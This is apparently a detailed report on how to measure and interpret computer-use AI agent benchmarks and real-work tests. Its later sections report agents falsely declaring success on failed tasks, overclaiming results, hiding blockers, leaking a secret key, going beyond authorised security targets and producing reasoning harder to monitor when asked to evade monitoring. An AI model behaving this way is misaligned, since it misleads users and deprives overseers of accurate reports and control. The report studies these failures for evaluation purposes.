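The test result is above 3.84, the usual threshold for statistical significance. If the versions had disagreed on 100 tasks, with 57 gains and 43 losses, the totals would have been the same but the test would have given only about 2. The benefit of pairing depends on how often the agents agree, which nobody can calculate from the two percentages alone.

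Nine of the ten highest entries in Yutori's copy of the OSWorld-Verified leaderboard are based on one run each, and Holo3 is based on two. The table lists a standard deviation of 0.0 for each single-run entry, which a reader could mistake for perfect consistency.

### Steps, effort and extra attempts

The number of steps an agent may take can change its score by more than the margin of error. These results are from Yutori's copy of the leaderboard:

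| Agent | 15 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.9% | 58.1% | 62.9% |
| CoACT-1 | 39.8% | 56.4% | 59.9% |
| Agent S2.5 with o3 | 39.0% | 54.2% | 56.0% |
| OpenCUA-72B | 39.0% | 44.9% | 45.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 31.2% | 43.9% | 41.4% |

Raising the step limit from 15 to 50 added 6 to 17 points, while raising it from 50 to 100 added at most 5. Sonnet 4's small drop is probably due to chance. More steps don't help if an agent has misunderstood the task. On *DSAgentBench* (2026), a test of data-science work on a desktop, raising the limit from 15 to 50 steps increased the success rate only from 24.5% to 25.8%.

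Greater reasoning effort has a less predictable effect. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* compared four models at lower and higher effort while keeping the benchmark and harness fixed. In 21 of 36 comparisons, higher effort produced equal or lower accuracy. The abstract describes this as higher effort "reducing accuracy in the majority of runs", which counts ties as reductions. The results are close to what chance would produce if effort made no difference, and the models are from 2025.

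*OSWorld-Science* (2026), which tests agents on scientific software, compared effort settings on 23 pathology tasks. Claude Opus 5 scored 44.1% at medium effort and 59.7% at maximum, including partial credit. Its score rose on eight tasks, fell on five and stayed the same on ten. With so few tasks, the 15.6-point gain was not statistically significant after correction for the number of settings tested. Claude Sonnet 5 scored best at high effort, with 22.0%, and fell to 18.3% at maximum.

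What the harness shows the model also matters. When Opus 5 could see only the latest screenshot, it scored 35.2% and took an average of 52 steps. With the last ten screenshots, it scored 57.0% and averaged 22 steps, apparently because it could see its earlier actions and stopped repeating them. Neither score was significantly different from the 44.1% it got with the default of five screenshots.

Access to a page's structure can have a larger effect. In *ComponentBench*, GPT-5 mini averaged 86.7% through the browser-automation framework and 52.5% from pixels. The format of the accessibility tree also matters. *A11y-Compressor* (2026) suggests that the model clicks more reliably when the tree lists the centre of each button instead of its top-left corner.

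On OSWorld 2.0, batching actions raised binary completion by about two points for Claude Opus 4.8 and four for Opus 4.7, both small gains for a benchmark with 108 tasks. Batching had a clearer effect on the number of steps, cutting it by about half.

Another way to raise a score is to attempt each task several times and have a model judge choose one result. Agent S3 with GPT-5 rose from 62.6% to 69.9% by choosing from ten attempts. A perfect judge would have reached about 78%, the agent's pass@10, so the actual judge captured roughly half of the possible gain. The final score is legitimate if the product works this way, but it shouldn't be compared with a single-attempt score as if the budgets were equal. A user may also be unable to undo the nine rejected attempts if the task is to send an email or book a flight.

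### Harness or model?

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the harness often matters more than the model when the models are similarly capable. On SWE-bench Pro, a coding benchmark, six leading models scored within 4.9 points of one another in a shared harness, but Claude Opus 4.5 gained 9.5 points when it moved from that harness to Claude Code. Zhang and colleagues conclude that leaderboards often credit models with gains that came from the harness.

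Liu and Han (*What Does a Harness Buy?*, 2026) point out that most harness comparisons run each combination of model and harness only once. They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and the minimal harness mini-SWE-agent, and repeated many of the runs unchanged. On 45 hard coding tasks, switching harnesses changed the result of 13% of tasks at the median, and so did rerunning the same harness.

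No harness was consistently best. On a larger set of coding tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of only 0.2 points across four models, with a 90% interval of −0.9 to +1.2. But OpenCode was 8 to 9 points behind with Qwen3.8-27B, apparently because it didn't continue replies that reached the output limit. It was 14 points ahead of mini-SWE-agent with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks.

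Both papers could be right, because the answer depends on which models and harnesses a study includes. Zhang and colleagues focus on models with similar scores, so they could find only a small model effect. Liu and Han's models ranged from 10 to 38 passes out of 45. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), which pools many benchmarks, found that scores varied 5.2 times as much between models as between harnesses. In *InfoOrgBench* (2026), which tests how well agents organise scattered information, most harness effects were no larger than the differences between identical runs.

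Harnesses seem to matter more for desktop work, at least for older models that click badly. On OSWorld-Verified with a 100-step limit, o3 scored 23.0% alone and 51.0% with Jedi-7B, a small model that locates items on the screen. Claude Opus 4.5 had less trouble clicking, but its scores still ranged from 66.0% to 76.3% across four agent frameworks that made one attempt per task. Code access alone can't explain that range, because the lowest- and highest-scoring frameworks both allowed code actions, while the one that didn't scored 67.1%.

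The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* includes some comparisons of harnesses running the same model. A harness built for a particular benchmark beat a general-purpose one in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce research, and in 11 of 12 on a small coding benchmark. The general-purpose harness was cheaper in 20 of the 24. On live websites, Claude models did better in Browser Use and OpenAI models did better in SeeAct, so using either harness for every model would have favoured one company.

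A specialised harness can also contain answers to the benchmark. The researchers discarded their results from one τ-bench harness after finding that its prompt included examples from the benchmark.

### Cost and time per success

A fairer comparison uses the cost per completed task, which includes the money spent on failed attempts. The cost of checking the work can change which agent is cheaper. Suppose one agent costs $2 per attempt and succeeds 40% of the time, while another costs $6 and succeeds 75% of the time. Without checking, they cost $5 and $8 per success. If a person's time to review each attempt costs $10, the figures become $30 and about $21, so the second agent is cheaper. These figures don't include the damage from mistakes the reviewer misses.

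Time per success works the same way. The published OSWorld 2.0 results don't give the time for each attempt, but the number of steps is a rough substitute when the model stays the same:

| Model and method | Steps per attempt | Steps per completed task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, single actions | 190.5 | 1,030 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, batched | 103.0 | 500 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, single actions | 318.4 | 2,290 |
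| Claude Opus 4.7, batched | 160.7 | 880 |

Models with similar scores can differ widely in cost. On *OSWorld-Science*, GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 22.6% at $0.23 per task, while Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 26.3% at $3.60. These scores include partial credit, so dividing cost by score wouldn't give the cost per completed task.

The harness affects cost too. Liu and Han found that the most expensive of the three harnesses cost less than 10% more than the cheapest for some models, but three to four times as much for another. Model prices also change quickly, as when the price of o3 fell by 80% after its release. Reports should therefore give token counts as well as dollars so that readers can recalculate the cost later.

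Cost is also the main reason testers publish a single run. According to *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026), testing one agent on eight of its selected benchmarks costs a median of about $800, so five runs would cost about $4,000. Five runs of OSWorld 2.0 with batched Claude Opus 4.8 would cost about $39,000 at launch prices. A tester who can't afford that could run every task once and repeat a random subset to estimate the agent's consistency.

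### What a reported score should state

A score needs enough detail for someone else to repeat the test and make a fair comparison. This invented entry shows the minimum:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | OSWorld-Verified, with the exact release and test dates |
| Tasks | 361 attempted, none missing; Google Drive tasks excluded |
| Model | Exact version, high reasoning effort |
| Harness | Name and version; last five screenshots; no accessibility tree; code and internet allowed |
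| Budget | 100 steps, one attempt per task, no retries |
| Grader | Official scripts, unmodified; no model judge or user simulator |
| Result | 80% binary completion, averaged over five runs; margin of ±4 points; pass^5 of 68% |
| Cost | $4 and 12 minutes per attempt; $5 and 15 minutes per success; token counts attached |

Internet access belongs on the list because it can change what a test measures. In Liu and Han's early runs with web access, DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published fix in 71% of attempts, so the researchers discarded those runs. The grader and user simulator matter for similar reasons. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) used the same Qwen model as the agent, judge and simulated user on OSWorld 2.0, and added command-line tools. The paper discloses this set-up, so readers can tell why its scores aren't directly comparable with the official ones.

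For work where mistakes are costly, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) also recommends reporting recurring failures and the severity of errors, and setting minimum acceptable results before the runs begin. Developers should publish the result of every task in every run so that anyone can calculate pass^k, find missing tasks and compare two agents on the same set of tasks.

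## From benchmark scores to real work

An employer considering an agent wants to know how well it will do the employer's own jobs, which come with vague requests and unwritten rules. There still seems to be no public data on how often deployed computer-use agents finish such jobs. The closest substitutes are tests built from work that people already do or that clients have already paid for.

### Could an agent work at Epoch AI?

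In October 2026, Epoch AI tried to automate some of its own work (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). It gave six models 11 tasks from five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model got roughly the background information a new employee would get, along with its own workspace and Google account. Each had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

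Epoch AI scored the agents' work with the rubrics it would use for an employee, and a score of 100% meant that an agent could take over the task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two top scorers, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric items on average. A colleague who submitted the same work would have had to revise all of it.

The missing 35% may also be the harder part. The models could suggest promising research directions, for example, but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the tested models' output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about those models.

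Fable 5.1 had trouble with design. It was given many examples of Epoch AI's house style but produced a chart too cluttered to read easily, while a staff designer made a simple one. In general, the best models did well on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis, but worse where they had to use judgement or infer a pattern from examples.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested those two models and four others on Epoch AI's tasks in November. None of these newer models met the standard for an employee, not even the two that lead Epoch AI's index of general AI capabilities.

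Part of this result may come from the choice of tasks. Epoch AI dropped a basic chart-making task in October because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try, and staff now partly automate that step. If Epoch AI keeps removing tasks that agents master, agents will keep failing the ones that remain, however much of the office's work they take over.

### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) covers a wider range of work. The Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs built it from 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators compare the agent's files with those a paid professional delivered. The automation rate is the share of projects where they judge the agent's work to be at least as good.

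In one project, a client wants a 3D model of an engagement ring with a differently cut stone, and realistic images of it in two colours of gold. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude Fable 5's ring looked much better than earlier agents' attempts, but the prongs holding the stone were crude and a client would not have accepted the work.

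The best automation rate has risen quickly. The project counts below are calculated from the rates:

| Date | Best agent | Automation rate | Projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Best agent at launch | 2.5% | 6 |
| Before July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

The last figure comes from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), which lists about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. With 240 projects, the margin of error on 41.3% is about six points, so chance can't explain the rise.

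Better working conditions explain some of Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.6. For the July runs, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a powerful graphics chip where needed. Most models had $50 per project, but Fable 5 had $150 because it costs more per token. Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% in the same round, so much of the lead probably came from the model, though Fable 5's larger budget makes it hard to say how much.

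The researchers also built a model judge that opened both sets of files and rated whether a client would accept the agent's work. They tuned it to match the human verdicts on four older agents, then tried it on two newer models. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while people accepted 6.3% and 8.3%. It mostly ranked the agents correctly, but a developer who relied on it would have overstated the newer models' success by a factor of two to three.

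One of GPT-5.5's submissions suggests why. For a bathroom redesign, it delivered an attractive image made with an image generator, but the 3D model that the image was supposed to show was untextured and misshapen. A judge can catch this only by opening the 3D model in the right program and looking at it, which is itself a computer-use task. Newer agents can evidently produce bad work that looks finished, so a judge tuned on older agents may be too lenient with them.

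Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, ran a similar test on 322 jobs that people had already completed to the client's satisfaction. Expert freelancers wrote 5 to 20 criteria for each job and labelled each one critical, important, optional or a pitfall, according to *What Your Agents Can’t Finish Without You*, an article in the trade publication People Managing People. An agent had to meet every critical criterion to complete a job. The article describes these jobs as the kind most favourable to automation, so the results don't represent freelance work in general.

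### Business records and professional files

*AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) is closer to function calling, because its agents work through APIs instead of a screen. It is based on common patterns of work at Zapier, a company that connects business applications. A single task may involve a customer database, an inbox, a calendar and a messaging service. The agent has to discover which API functions it needs, follow a written policy, and enter the right data in each application.

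The applications are simulations that reject requests with missing fields and return errors as the real ones do. After each attempt, a script checks the final data for changes the agent should have made and changes it should not have made. According to Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*, the agent passes only if every check succeeds. An agent that updated every customer's record in the hope of including the right one would fail.

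In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra passed 41.4% of these tasks and Claude Fable 5.1 passed 31.4%. The older models in BFCL's April entries mostly score above 80% on curated single calls, so writing a correct call is probably a small part of finishing a business process.

*Agents' Last Exam* tests professional work more broadly, with tasks covering 55 subfields in 13 groups of industries. Each task comes from a project that an expert has already delivered, according to Snorkel AI's introductory post, *Agents' Last Exam* (2026). The agent works on a real machine, and code checks the files it leaves behind.

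The Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam* leaderboard lists both a pass rate and a score that includes partial credit. The last column assumes that the listed costs cover one run of the 147 public tasks:

| Model | Full passes | Score | Total cost | Cost per full pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 38.2% | 63.2% | $1,340 | $24 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 34.2% | 59.3% | $1,100 | $22 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 32.2% | 56.5% | $318 | $7 |

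Astra finishes about one job in three, but OpenAI's launch page lists only its 59.3% score, which a reader could easily mistake for the share of jobs it finishes. Results are far lower on the benchmark's hardest tasks, where the abstract of *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) gives an average full pass rate of 2.6%. A June write-up of a talk by the benchmark's developers, also called *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), puts that average below 1%. The two averages may cover different agents.

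According to the paper's abstract, the gap between high scores and limited economic use is "largely an evaluation problem", because common benchmarks don't track performance on valuable work. Better tests would help buyers choose, but Epoch AI's results suggest that the agents' limits matter at least as much.

Researchers disagree about whether a benchmark should represent the whole economy. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) criticise *Agents' Last Exam* for choosing fields from an official list of occupations. They argue that frontier models will matter most in a few fields, such as chip design and finance, and that many jobs can't justify the price of the best models. That is a good reason to use a narrower test for tracking frontier progress, but the broader sample is still more useful for estimating how much ordinary office work agents could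 do.

Three models have scores on OSWorld 2.0 and both of these benchmarks in OpenAI's table, which allows a rough check on how results carry over:

| Model | OSWorld 2.0, offline tasks, partial score | Agents' Last Exam, score | AutomationBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | 59.3% | 41.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70.2% | 55.5% | 26.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.7% | 53.6% | 18.1% |

The models rank in the same order on all three tests, but the gaps between them differ greatly. Astra leads Sol by seven points on OSWorld 2.0 and passes more than twice as many AutomationBench tasks. A desktop score may therefore help identify the better of two models but give little idea of how many jobs either will finish.

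### Requirements nobody wrote down

People at work often leave out of their requests things that a colleague would know. Epoch AI's designers, for instance, expect an uncluttered chart even when nobody asks for one.

Benchmark developers remove such gaps to make grading fairer, but this also makes the task less like a request from a busy manager. GPT-5 scored higher on OSWorld when the instructions were clarified, which suggests how much the gaps can hurt an agent's performance, though faulty graders account for some of the gain.

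Realistic benchmarks also tend to supply the material a task requires. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* describes a task from GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work, in which an account manager must prepare a quote for medical equipment. The agent receives the request and a spreadsheet of prices, but must find the relevant international standards online. In an office, it might first have to find out which of several price lists is current.

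An agent can often fill such a gap by asking. When *OSWORLD 2.0* launched, the agents it tested tended to guess instead, and they dropped requirements the user had stated. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is better at asking questions when the answer could change the outcome, and that in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, it can keep working on other things while it waits for a reply. Astra's launch page gives no success rate for this, so it's hard to tell how often the model still guesses.

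### How small errors add up

Even an agent that rarely makes mistakes can fail most long jobs. Suppose each step has the same chance $e$ of an error that ruins the result, and that the errors are independent. The chance of completing $n$ steps is:

$$
P = (1-e)^n
$$

The table applies this to about 30 steps, typical of leading agents on the original OSWorld, and to 318, the average for Claude Opus 4.7 on OSWorld 2.0:

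| Chance of an error at each step | Success over 30 steps | Success over 318 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 74% | 4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 97% | 73% |

An agent with the higher error rate looks fairly good on short tasks and almost useless on long ones. But it can improve in two ways, by making fewer errors or by catching them. If it repairs a share $r$ of its errors before they do damage, the formula becomes:

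$$
P = \bigl(1-e(1-r)\bigr)^n
$$

An agent that makes one error per 100 steps and repairs half of its errors would complete 20% of the 318-step jobs. If it repaired 90%, it would complete 73%, the same as an agent that made a tenth as many errors and repaired none.

These figures depend heavily on the assumption that errors are independent. An agent might understand the job in 80% of attempts and make no errors in those, but misunderstand it in the other 20% and get 5% of its steps wrong. It would still average 99% accuracy per step, but it would complete about 80% of the 318-step jobs instead of the 4% expected with independent errors, because all its errors fall in a fifth of its attempts. Average accuracy per step therefore can't predict completion unless you know how the errors cluster. Many errors, such as a click on empty space, also do no lasting harm.

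The evidence on task length is mixed. Completion on OSWorld 2.0 fell to zero on the longest tasks, but the Center for AI Safety found that success on the RLI was no lower on tasks that took professionals longer. Human time may be a poor guide to how many chances an agent has to fail. Current models can finish in minutes some coding or digital art tasks that would take a person hours, yet they can't transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly.

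Agents can also complete long sequences of steps when mistakes are recoverable. Mantell and Stewart report that GPT-6 Astra won 98% of its runs of the strategy game Slay the Spire at base difficulty, operating the game through the screen. A run requires many decisions, but a player can recover from a weak one. At the hardest setting, where mistakes presumably do more damage, Astra won 17% of its runs, compared with an estimated 85% for top human players.

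### Agents that report success anyway

Agents often don't check their own work critically enough to catch errors. On the RLI, the Center for AI Safety found that they overrated what they had produced, so it added a second agent to act as a demanding client. The second agent opened the files, took screenshots, compared the work with the brief and sent it back for changes until it approved the work or the money ran out. The results improved, though the researchers don't say by how much.

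An agent that misses its own error will usually report that the job is done. According to Zapier, agents on AutomationBench declared success in 72% to 91% of the tasks they failed. Suppose an agent passes 41.4% of tasks, as GPT-6 Astra does, and always reports its real successes. If it also claimed success in 72% of its failures, about half of its "done" messages would be true. At 91%, the figure would be 44%. Astra's rate of false claims may be lower, since the range covers the agents on Zapier's leaderboard as a group.

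Agents also make false claims in research work. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which agents tried to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. The agents achieved at most 15% of that method's gain, but they claimed more in their write-ups than their results supported.

Newer models don't improve steadily in this respect. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that its November models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention what had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduced these omissions, so how often a model reports such problems may depend on the product it runs in.

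Most benchmarks give an agent no credit for admitting that it couldn't finish a task. If a required file is missing, a final-state check gives the agent zero whether it reports the problem or hides it. Hiding the problem may do the user much more harm, because they could send the unfinished work to a client instead of taking a minute to find the file.

### Harm behind a passing grade

An agent can also finish a task while causing damage elsewhere. OSWorld 2.0 checks for such damage separately, and that check revealed that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had earned a full score while uploading a secret access key. AutomationBench instead fails any attempt that makes unwanted changes. This keeps harmful attempts from passing, but the overall score then doesn't distinguish an agent that damages records from one that leaves work undone.

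Kuntz, Duzan and colleagues (2025) built *OS-Harm* on top of OSWorld to test for harm directly. Its 150 tasks cover harmful requests from users, malicious instructions planted in material the agent reads, and harmful mistakes the agent makes without prompting. The 2025 models they tested complied with many harmful requests and occasionally took unsafe actions on their own.

OpenAI has published more recent figures from an internal benchmark of computer-use tasks that it selected to provoke bad behaviour. The table shows the rate of bad outcomes, so lower is better. Auto-review is a safeguard in Codex that can refuse an action the agent wants to take:

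| Model | Without auto-review | With auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.5% | Not listed |
| Claude Opus 5 | 11.5% | Not listed |
| Claude Fable 5 | 18.3% | Not listed |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22.0% | 4.3% |

Opus 5 trailed Astra by only 2.4 points on OSWorld 2.0 but had nearly five times Astra's rate of bad outcomes here, a difference that a completion score can't show.

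OpenAI chose difficult tasks, so the rates don't estimate how often these models cause harm in ordinary use. OpenAI also designed the test, ran it on its rivals' models and doesn't state the number of tasks on its launch page. All the models ran in the same generic harness, so the first column compares the models fairly, but not the products built on them. Auto-review cut Sol's rate by about 80%, and Anthropic's products may have protections that the test left out.

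After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI also built a test that gives a model a hard or impossible security task and the opportunity to go beyond its authorised target. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and Astra never did. But OpenAI found that when it asked the models to evade monitoring, Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's, so a reviewer relying on it might miss some bad behaviour.

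### Why agents may be more useful than they look

Scores on realistic work are rising so fast that any failure rate is soon out of date. The best RLI result rose from 15.8% to 41.3% in about four months. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, considers Fable 5.2 close to matching most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer. He says it still falls well behind in important areas, but no longer because of simple errors. This is one experienced user's impression, formed partly during early access to the model. It fits the RLI's rise better than it fits Epoch AI's verdict, although an agent can produce excellent work in many fields and still fail every item on a short list of demanding jobs.

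Some recorded failures may also be good work that the grader rejected, a problem that audits found in OSWorld and WebArena. This could affect AutomationBench and *Agents' Last Exam*, which check results with code. It is less of a concern for the RLI, where people compare the finished work and the model judge that was tried graded far too generously.

Better harnesses could help too, as the critic on the RLI and the extra instructions in Codex did. Epoch AI allows agents one attempt without help, whereas in most offices a new employee can ask questions and revise a first draft. An agent that meets 65% of the requirements might meet many more after a round of comments, though writing them would take someone's time.

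Most people already use AI in this supervised way. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* reports from its polling that people who use AI at work still mostly use it for part of a task. An agent that often fails can still save them time. Suppose a job takes a person $T$ hours, checking the agent's attempt takes $v$ hours, and the agent succeeds with probability $p$. If the person redoes every failed job from the beginning, the average time is:

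$$
v + (1-p)T
$$

This is less than $T$ whenever $p$ is greater than $v/T$. At Fable 5.2's 41.3%, the agent saves time if checking takes less than about 41% of the time the job would take by hand. For an eight-hour job that takes an hour to check, the average falls to 5.7 hours. Reusing parts of the failed attempts would save more.

The calculation leaves out the agent's price and assumes that the reviewer catches every mistake. The saving is largest for jobs that are slow to do and quick to check, such as drawing a floor plan from a list of measurements. It is smaller for expense claims because they are slow to check.
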